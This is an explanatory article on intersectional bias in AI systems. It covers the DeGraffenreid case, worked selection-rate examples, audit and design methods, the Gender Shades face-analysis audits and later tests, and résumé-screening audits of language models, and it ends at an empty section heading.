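# Intersectional bias in AI systems: what audits find and what preventive design achieves

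## What intersectional bias is, and two ways of dealing with it

Intersectional bias in an AI system is unfair treatment of an *intersectional subgroup*, meaning people who share two or more characteristics, such as Black women or poor non-native speakers. Employers now use software to screen applicants, police forces use it to search for faces, and welfare offices use it to choose which claims to investigate. The usual check compares women with men and, separately, Black people with white people. A system can pass both comparisons and still treat Black women far worse than most other people. There are two broad ways of dealing with this. Auditors test existing systems for the bias, and designers try to prevent it during development. Both approaches rest on an idea from American employment law.

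### A complaint that fitted neither category

In the 1970s five Black women, including Emma DeGraffenreid, sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant, where the union contract required "last hired, first fired". According to the hiring figures in the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired six for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which brought the total to 155 in a workforce of roughly 8,500. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production.

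The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system carried old discrimination forward, since women whom the company would not have hired in 1965 could hardly have built up seniority by 1974. They sued on behalf of Black women as a class under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (1976) refused to let them sue as that class. They could bring a race claim, a sex claim or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". The judge worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

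The judge then considered the sex and race claims separately. The sex claim failed on its merits, partly because General Motors had hired women before Title VII took effect, though those women were white. Some of them worked in the cushion room, where the plant made seats and upholstery and where no Black woman worked. The case became famous for this ruling, which used the company's record on white women to answer a complaint about Black women. The race claim failed for procedural reasons. The judge accepted that it was viable but wanted it merged with another race suit against the company, and when the judge in that suit declined, the first judge dismissed the whole action. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. It affirmed part of the result on other grounds, citing two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent the rest back.

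The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw gave the problem its name. Her paper *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) argued that courts used a "single-axis framework", in which white women's experience defined sex discrimination and Black men's experience defined race discrimination. Under this framework, the law protects Black women only where their experience matches that of white women or Black men. Crenshaw also noted that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination combines race and sex too, yet she found no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

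In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a second case in the article, Moore, a Black woman, alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The Ninth Circuit agreed that she could not represent all women at the company because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black female. This left her with statistics on Black women alone. They had held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue, but promoting two more would have brought them up to the expected number, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

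Other courts disagreed with *DeGraffenreid* fairly early. Crenshaw cites a 1980 Fifth Circuit decision that Title VII does protect Black women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, later took the position in its compliance manual that discrimination against Black women is unlawful even if the employer treats white women well, according to Lorman's *EEOC Revises Compliance Manual to Target More Contemporary Forms of Discrimination*. The statistical habit of checking one characteristic at a time has lasted longer than the legal doctrine in *DeGraffenreid*.

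### A worked example

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, 100 each from white men, white women, Black men and Black women. A screening program passes 20 of the white men, 60 of the white women, 60 of the Black men and 20 of the Black women. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. The rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants. A *single-attribute test*, which compares groups on one characteristic at a time, therefore shows no difference.

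Black women are selected at a rate of 20%, compared with 60% for the most-selected groups. Their *impact ratio* is therefore 20% divided by 60%, or 0.33. Under the *four-fifths rule*, an American rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny.

White men do just as badly as Black women in this example. When the four groups are the same size, lowering Black women's rate leaves the single-attribute rates equal only if white men's rate falls by the same amount. Perfect concealment therefore requires a special pattern, which may be rare in practice. But real tests tolerate some difference between groups, so they can also miss much more ordinary patterns.

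It helps here to separate three claims that people often run together when they talk about intersectional bias:

- a subgroup fares worst;
- single-attribute tests hide this;
- the subgroup's disadvantage differs from the sum of the disadvantages attached to each characteristic.

If the disadvantage equals that sum, it is an *additive effect*. The *interaction* is the part of the subgroup's treatment that the sum doesn't predict. In a case with equal groups, the sum for Black women is the overall selection rate plus two differences: women's rate minus the overall rate, and Black applicants' rate minus the overall rate. The table shows this calculation for the example above and for three other invented sets of selection rates. In all four, the ratio between women's and men's rates happens to equal the ratio between Black and white applicants' rates, so one column shows both.

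| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Single-attribute ratio | Black women's impact ratio | Sum predicts for Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite extremes | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 40% | −20 points |
| Small penalties | 60% | 52% | 52% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 44% | 0 |
| Large penalties | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 20% | 0 |
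| Overlapping penalties | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 30% | +10 points |

The "small penalties" row is probably the most worrying. Being a woman and being Black each lower the selection rate by eight points. Either penalty alone passes the four-fifths rule, but together they put Black women below the threshold. There is no interaction, so an auditor who looked only for one would report nothing wrong. In the "large penalties" row, Black women are as badly off relative to the top group as in the original example, but both single-attribute tests detect a problem, and removing the two separate penalties would solve it entirely. In the "overlapping penalties" row, the interaction works in Black women's favour: they do no worse than white women or Black men, although adding the two penalties predicts that they would. An interaction describes how penalties combine, which is a separate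 question from whether anyone is worse off.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the "large penalties" example, a white woman and a Black man each have two-thirds of a white man's chance. If penalties multiplied instead of adding, a Black woman's chance would be about 27%, four-ninths of a white man's. Her actual chance is 20%, so the same data contain a clear interaction in ratios but none in percentage points. A study that reports an interaction has to state which scale it used.

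Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" is a claim about interaction, while her analysis of *DeGraffenreid* is mostly about concealment. The hiring figures in that case support the claim of concealment, but showing an interaction would also require figures for white women, Black men and white men. Computer scientists have since developed ways to measure both. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe systems that are fair to each group considered separately but unfair to the subgroups where they overlap. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) formally tests whether a subgroup's treatment differs from the sum of the separate group effects.

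### Selection rates, error rates and why they conflict

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies adopted for hiring tests. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, give the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the practice fails the rule. They note that many computer scientists cite the rule as a measure of legal compliance, but the guidelines are more flexible. A smaller gap can still count as evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. In the strict sense, *adverse impact* is a difference that fails the four-fifths rule and is also statistically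 significant.

The guidelines apply the rule to "any race, sex, or ethnic group". Their record-keeping list has the sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, but no combinations of the two. An employer could keep records for every group on that list and never calculate a rate for Black women.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions, which concern practices that produce unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's intent, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. The impact ratio is useful even without the guidelines,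 and New York City's law on auditing hiring tools also uses it.

Small numbers are a harder problem for subgroups than for whole groups, as Moore discovered. If each group in the "small penalties" row shrinks from 100 applicants to 25, the program selects 11 Black women and 15 white men. The impact ratio is still 0.73, but a gap of four people would not be statistically significant on any standard test. Subgroups also multiply quickly. Two sexes and five racial groups make ten subgroups, adding three age bands makes thirty, and adding a yes-or-no question about disability makes sixty, so 600 applicants would leave an average of ten in each. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* was right that combining categories multiplies the groups, whether or not the conclusion he drew from it was right. Gohar and Cheng treat how finely to divide people as an unsolved problem.

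*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that exceeds what sampling noise could plausibly explain. If the confidence interval around the gap includes zero, the measured unfairness is zero. This guards against false alarms, but a small subgroup can suffer real harm and still score zero until someone collects more data on it.

Selection rates also don't measure whether the decisions were correct. To measure this, auditors use error rates, especially the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of people the system flags among those it should not flag. In a system that looks for welfare fraud, false positives are honest claimants who end up under investigation.

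A system can be fair when judged by its false-positive rates and unfair when judged by how often it flags each group, and better engineering does not always help. If 50 of 100 welfare claims in group A contain errors, and 20 of 100 in group B do, a perfect model flags 50 claims in A and 20 in B. Its false-positive rate is zero for both groups, but it flags A two and a half times as often. To flag both groups at 50%, the welfare office would have to investigate 30 of the 80 correct claims in B, a false-positive rate of 37.5% against zero in A. To flag both at 20%, it would have to ignore 30 faulty claims in A. This conflict arises whenever the groups' error rates differ, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The problem is worse in practice because the error rates usually come from past investigations, and the investigators may have looked harder at some people than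 at others.

Another weakness of ratios is that an employer can improve them by *levelling down*, which means making groups equal by worsening results for the better-off. In the original example, the employer could bring every impact ratio to 1.0 by cutting the selection rates of white women and Black men to 20%, without selecting any more Black women.

### Who audits, and what they can see

*External audits* are tests of a finished system by people who did not build it. Academics, journalists and campaign groups run them, usually after release and usually using only the system's inputs and outputs. In a common form, the *counterfactual audit*, the auditor submits the same résumé repeatedly, changes only a signal of identity such as the name, and compares the scores. With enough repetitions to average out random variation, any remaining difference must come from that signal. This is strong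 evidence about cause, and the auditor can get it without the company's cooperation. But the résumés are usually artificial, and the auditor cannot see who actually applies, what data the developer trained the system on, or what an employer does with the score. The developer can also change the system soon after the test.

In a *cooperative audit*, the company gives outsiders its code, data and documents under agreed terms, before or after release. The auditors can then check things they couldn't see from outside, such as whether the code carries out the fairness procedure that the company advertises. They give up some independence, because the company has a say in which questions they may ask and may be funding the work.

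Legislators can also make audits compulsory, with the law determining who must commission them, how often, which measures the auditor computes and what the public gets to see. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools tested every year by an independent auditor. The auditor may see only a table of outcomes by group. The measures and scope set by the law affect which biases an audit can find. If a law required only single-attribute rates, a program with the selection rates in the first example would pass. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies usually left the separate steps of a hiring process alone if the process as a whole showed no adverse impact, so a biased screening test could escape notice when a later interview offset it.

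### Where designers can intervene

A *design-stage intervention* is a choice made before deployment to prevent bias. The people who make that choice have access to the system that most auditors lack, and they can change the system if they find a problem.

Developers' first technical opportunity to reduce bias comes before training, when they can collect more examples from subgroups that the data barely cover, correct unreliable labels, or give some records more weight. They need access to the training data and must know who belongs to which subgroup, which is often the main obstacle. Privacy law may keep a company from holding data on race. Gohar and Cheng review methods that work without demographic data, some of which train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

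During training, engineers who control the model can change its objective to penalize unequal treatment as well as inaccuracy. They can also leave the model alone and adjust its predictions afterwards, for example by moving the cut-off score. Either way, they must first choose a fairness measure and list the subgroups it covers. Engineers who constrain a model on race and on sex separately can still end up with one like the program in the first example, so researchers developed algorithms for subgroup fairness.

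A *release test* takes place once there is a working model. Developers, or the organisation that ordered the system, measure the model's performance for each subgroup and hold it back if it misses a standard they set in advance. They have full access to the model but still have to guess how the people it will be used on differ from those in the test data. A failed test stops the launch only if someone has both the authority and a reason to stop it.

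The last option is not to build the system, or to abandon it. This decision belongs to managers, public officials or elected politicians, who can make it before engineering begins or after a failed test. They need less technical access than anyone else, but they do need a clear account of what the system is for and how the existing procedure treats people, since human caseworkers and recruiters are biased too. Under a milder version of this idea in the 1978 guidelines, an employer choosing between two selection procedures that serve it about equally well should use the one with less adverse impact.

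Developers also audit their own systems before release, so the two approaches overlap. An internal audit can use the same measures as an external one, with far better access to the system, and a release test is an internal audit used to decide whether to launch. Some training methods have an audit built in. In the ones Gohar and Cheng describe, one algorithm repeatedly searches for the subgroup that the model treats worst, while another revises the model in response. Internal audits have no outside reader, so a company that finds its product performs poorly for Black women can either fix it or launch it without disclosing the result.

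## The Gender Shades audit of face analysis and what followed

In the spring of 2017, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, all offered software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. None of them reported its accuracy on a standard test, either overall or for each intersectional subgroup. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured both in *Gender Shades*, with the same access as any software developer using the products and no information from the companies about the training data. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not wholly external, but the method did not depend on her job there.

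### Building the test

Measuring errors on darker-skinned women requires many photographs of them, and the existing test sets had few. IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, included about 22 darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have a high share of women, and most people in the six countries have skin towards the darker or lighter end of the range. The portraits have steady light and sitters who face the camera, so errors would probably be higher on ordinary snapshots.

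A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps and is used by doctors to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a mistake of one step matters only at the boundary between III and IV. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race because racial categories change from country to country and each covers a wide range of skin colours. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Black women as a racial group. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did. The benchmark was 21.3% darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

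They then ran the portraits through all three products and calculated what share of each group received the wrong label.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
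| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls this error rate one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that are wrong. Its other figures only add up if the rate for women is the share of women whom the software labelled male.)

### What the averages concealed

Single-attribute tests would have detected bias here, unlike in the hiring example of the previous section, because every product did worse on women than on men and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. But those tests would not have shown how severe the problem was or who was affected. IBM's error rate for women, 20.3%, is an average of 7.1% for lighter women and 34.7% for darker women (about 94 of the 271 in the benchmark). With a sample of that size, chance could move the 34.7% figure by perhaps six points either way, far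 too little to explain the gap.

Skin type made a difference to Face++'s accuracy only among women. The software did about as well on darker men as on lighter men. An engineer who saw only the error rates for men and women combined, 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, would wrongly look for a general difficulty with dark skin.

All three products also show an interaction when errors are measured in percentage points: the error rate for darker women is higher than the separate gaps for gender and skin type predict when added together. IBM's error rate was 6.8 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 11.7 points higher for darker men. Adding both gaps to the rate for lighter men predicts 18.8% for darker women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. The same method predicts 7.7% for Microsoft and 5.9% for Face++, while the actual rates were 20.8% and 34.5%. (The table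 in the previous section measured from the average of all groups, which makes any interaction a quarter of this size.) For IBM, the interaction changes direction when measured in ratios. Its error rate was about 24 times as high for lighter women as for lighter men, and 40 times as high for darker men, so multiplying the ratios predicts an impossible 284% for darker women. Ratios are a poor scale here because the error rate for lighter men rests on a single mistake.

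Skin type and country nearly coincide in the benchmark. All the Senegalese and Rwandan members of parliament were classed as darker and 97% of the Europeans as lighter, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Errors caused by poor photographs could therefore be mistaken for errors caused by dark skin. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Error rates for darker women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft's product made no mistakes on anyone else. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter women, so the near-perfect results for that group are weak evidence. The comparison between darker women and darker men is much stronger because it involves about 150 women and 190 men.

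The audit does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. They could not check this without access to that data.

### The second test

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, with their names removed, and it became public in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its software, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji ran the same benchmark in August 2018 on the new versions and on products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates, in percentage points.

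| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies from the first audit. Results for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or improved slightly, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's product, by contrast, mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

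Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group. Nobody ran the benchmark on their products in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, which is partly why Buolamwini and Raji chose it. And a subgroup with an error rate of 35% has far more room to improve than one with 0.3%, so almost any general upgrade would have helped darker-skinned women most. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence of the audit's influence. It very probably led them to give the work higher priority. How many percentage points of the improvement it accounts for is unknown, and IBM acted so fast that it may already have had an upgrade under way.

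It is also uncertain whether the companies fixed the underlying problem or only improved their scores on the benchmark. They did not have the benchmark, but the paper contained everything they needed to rebuild it. IBM tested its new version on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, whereas Buolamwini and Raji measured 17.0%.

Most of the discrepancy seems to come from which labels each side counted. IBM counted only labels that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted the most likely label regardless of confidence. A company can reasonably say that customers should ignore low-confidence results, but that only helps if customers do so. In the 2017 test, IBM's software was also least confident about darker women, so a strict cut-off would leave more of them without a label. The auditors did not test a second balanced set of faces,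 which would have been the best way to find out whether the gains extended beyond parliamentary portraits.

### From classifying gender to recognising people

A vendor can also object that classifying faces by gender is a different task from recognising a person. Recognition software compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same individual. It need not assign a gender, and a company could do one task well and the other badly. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites Gender Shades as proof that police face searches are biased. For the same reason, the 2018 improvements in gender classification are not evidence that recognition became fairer.

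The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests recognition directly. Its first large study of differences between groups, in 2019, covered 189 algorithms and compared results by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False positives, in which the software mistakes two people for one, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates. The objection about tasks was therefore right in principle, but the more relevant test also showed higher error rates for much the same people.

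The Security Industry Association responded for the industry in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, arguing that these are large ratios between very small error rates. In one of NIST's examples, the false-positive rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but it was still one mistake in a thousand comparisons. The association added that the weakest algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to reach customers.

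Both points are true, and the first matters a lot when someone unlocks a phone. But a police search compares one photograph with a whole database. At the rates in that example, a search against 10,000 photographs of other Black women would produce about ten false matches, compared with two or three for a search against 10,000 photographs of other Black men. These estimates are rough because police can set a stricter threshold for a search, and some search programs do more than run many separate comparisons.

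NIST still publishes such figures, but only some of the current ones are by subgroup. The false-positive table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, it lists the best and worst rates among those groups. But its other columns compare people by a single attribute. The ratio between women and men is averaged over 25 combinations of region and age, and the ratio between East Africans and East Europeans over ten combinations of age and sex. For false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of one person, the table gives results only by region of birth. Because the groups are based on region of birth, there is also no figure for Black American women.

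*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides from June 2026, charts false positives for more than thirty search algorithms across eight groups defined by region of birth and sex. According to the slides, accuracy has improved greatly since 2017, but demographic differences are still a caveat. Grother also warns about organisations that keep using old algorithms.

British police, for example, search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs with a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The National Physical Laboratory tested this version for the government and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference database of about 180,000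 images. In some searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

At a threshold of 0.8, such false matches came up in 3.8% of searches for women and 5.5% of searches for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The overall rate for Black people is far below the rate for Black women and far above the rate for Black men, the same pattern as with Face++ eight years earlier. These errors can harm the people in the database, who may be listed as possible suspects.

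At a threshold of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the software found the right person in only 92% of the searches where it should have, and in 87% of those searches for Black people. With no threshold, it found the right person in nearly all of them. Whatever the developer does, users of the software have to choose between fewer false positives and more correct matches. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Police had known about the bias for over a year when the Home Office publicly admitted it in December 2025. The government is now replacing the software with an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes settings at which the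 new algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation.

### A test set with consent

Covering every subgroup better requires more photographs of its members, and the easiest source is the web. After Gender Shades, IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset from pictures on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to take part in face recognition research. Sony AI tried to avoid this problem with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe how they paid people around the world for photographs of themselves, obtained written consent, and gave everyone the right to withdraw later and keep the payment.

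FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with nearly 45% of the images from Africa. The participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to guess gender from pictures. The labels also include skin type, hairstyle, pose and lighting. Dividing people by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin type produces 1,234 subgroups, but half have nine images or fewer.

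The researchers tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The largest gaps were between groups that combined several attributes. Some of this is expected, because dividing people into smaller groups widens the gap between the best and worst results even if the model treats everyone alike. For a closer comparison, the researchers kept only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

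An auditor who assumed from Gender Shades that darker-skinned women always fare worst would have been wrong about two programs that find faces, RetinaFace and MTCNN. RetinaFace did best on people with she/her pronouns, the lightest skin type and Asian ancestry, and worst on people with he/him pronouns, the second-lightest skin type and African ancestry. MTCNN did best on people with she/her pronouns, the second-lightest skin type and African ancestry, and worst on people with he/him pronouns, type IV skin and European ancestry.

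Results also depend on the test set. Models that detect people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET. For one of those models, the difference by skin tone was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at images where most of the body was visible. A ranking of subgroups from one benchmark, including the parliamentary one, may therefore partly reflect how people posed.

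FHIBE's extra labels can also help developers find a remedy. Three models that check identity were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could train the model to handle changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Hair also affected how CLIP, a general model that links images with text, classified gender. It often misclassified people with he/him pronouns and long hair, which fits Buolamwini and Gebru's suspicion that conventions of appearance caused some of the errors they found.

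FHIBE can reveal a gap, but the developer still has to change the training or find better training data to fix it, and FHIBE is much too small to supply that data. The images and fixed costs came to about $758,500, or roughly $74 for each image in the final set, not counting wages for the 25 people who worked on it for some part of two to three years. Xiang and colleagues say that collecting images with consent on the scale that training requires is still an unsolved problem. FHIBE's images may also be too easy, since people tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and on many tasks models scored higher on FHIBE than on pictures from the web. A model that does well on FHIBE could still do badly on a blurred frame from a security camera, at whatever threshold the police have chosen.

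## Résumé audits of language models by race and gender

Buolamwini and Gebru could count errors because every portrait in their benchmark had a right answer. A résumé has no correct score, so an auditor can't check a hiring program's ratings the same way. Comparing real applicants doesn't isolate bias either, because if a program passes more white men than Black women, the white men in that pool may have had more experience. A counterfactual audit avoids both problems by comparing the ratings given to copies of one résumé that differ only in the name or pronouns.

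Economists developed résumé audits to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of the best-known experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found that white names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

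Most recent audits of this kind test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read an application and answer questions about it. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), standard fairness toolkits are of little help in these audits because they expect labelled data on a real population. Auditors therefore have to produce the matched résumés themselves.

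### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models from 2023 and 2024: E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. A search tool can then rank résumés by how close their vectors are to a job description's vector, without prompting a chatbot to evaluate them.

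The audit used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. Wilson and Caliskan put one of 80 names at the top of each résumé, with 20 names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. They wrote ten versions of the search instruction, measured how close résumés and job descriptions were under each one, and averaged the results. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. Before adding names, they confirmed that résumés scored higher for jobs in their own occupation than for other jobs, for every model and occupation.

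The researchers imitated a shortlist by keeping the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. Every group had the same résumés and the same number of names, so without bias each group would fill an equal share of the shortlist. They used a chi-square test to check whether the shares differed by more than chance would explain. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each of three models in each of nine occupations.

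| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In the test of race alone, white names were ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. (8.6% of 27 is not a whole number, so these two figures probably pool tests at more than one cut-off.)

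Black men fared worst, losing to white men in every test and to Black women in two-thirds of them. An employer who looked only at the gender result in the first row and responded by moving women's résumés up the list would push Black men further down. Men came out ahead overall, which is a little odd because neither white men nor Black men did so against women of their own race. Part of the reason may be that the tests took their top 10% from different pools of résumés. Wilson and Caliskan did not compare Black women directly with white men.

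People often misread these figures as selection rates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) themselves write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, that Black men were selected "0% of the time" compared with white men, which sounds as if no Black man ever reached the shortlist. The zero means that Black men did not have a significantly larger share of the shortlist than white men in any of the 27 tests. A significant gap can still be small, especially as the chi-square test treats every shortlisted résumé as a separate observation although the same résumés and names recur. The counts therefore can't show how large the interaction between race and gender is, but they suggest that there is one, since being male made little difference for white names and a large one for Black names.

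The result for race depended on how common the chosen names were. Language models handle common words differently from rare ones, so Wilson and Caliskan checked how often each first name appears in a public collection of web text, which they used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. In the main tests, they chose white names about 5.5 times as common as the Black names, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the US. When they used white names that were as common as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 14 of 27 tests and white names ahead in six.

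White names are more common, so the main tests come closer to what Black applicants would face, and those applicants could lose out whatever the mechanism. But the second set is better evidence of how the models respond to race as such. In that set, the models still responded to race in 20 of the 27 tests, but more often in favour of Black names. Wilson and Caliskan did not repeat the four-group comparison with these names, so it is unknown whether the models would still prefer white men to Black men in all 27 tests. The Black male names also include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may signal religion as much as race.

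### Scoring résumés with chatbots

An and colleagues (2025) also found Black men at a disadvantage, using a different method. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and asked five models to score them from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

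GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. If the gaps for white women and Black men simply added together, Black women would have scored 0.08 below white men, so the interaction is about 0.46 points in Black women's favour. A test of race alone would have missed nearly all of this, since Black names averaged only 0.07 points below white names across men and women. Black women's advantage over white women offset most of Black men's disadvantage.

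Differences of a third of a point matter only for applicants who score near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Black men's impact ratio would be roughly 0.91, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The effect is small, but it could add up if many employers used the same model in the same way.

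In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the newest from early 2024, then rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

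Women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than white ones. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a later version of the study with 11 models, in which women and people of colour were again rated slightly above white men, often by only a few percentage points. The 2024 analysis estimated separate effects for gender and race, with no term for their combination, so it would miss a pattern like the one An and colleagues found, in which Black women gain and Black men lose.

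### Models from 2023 to 2026

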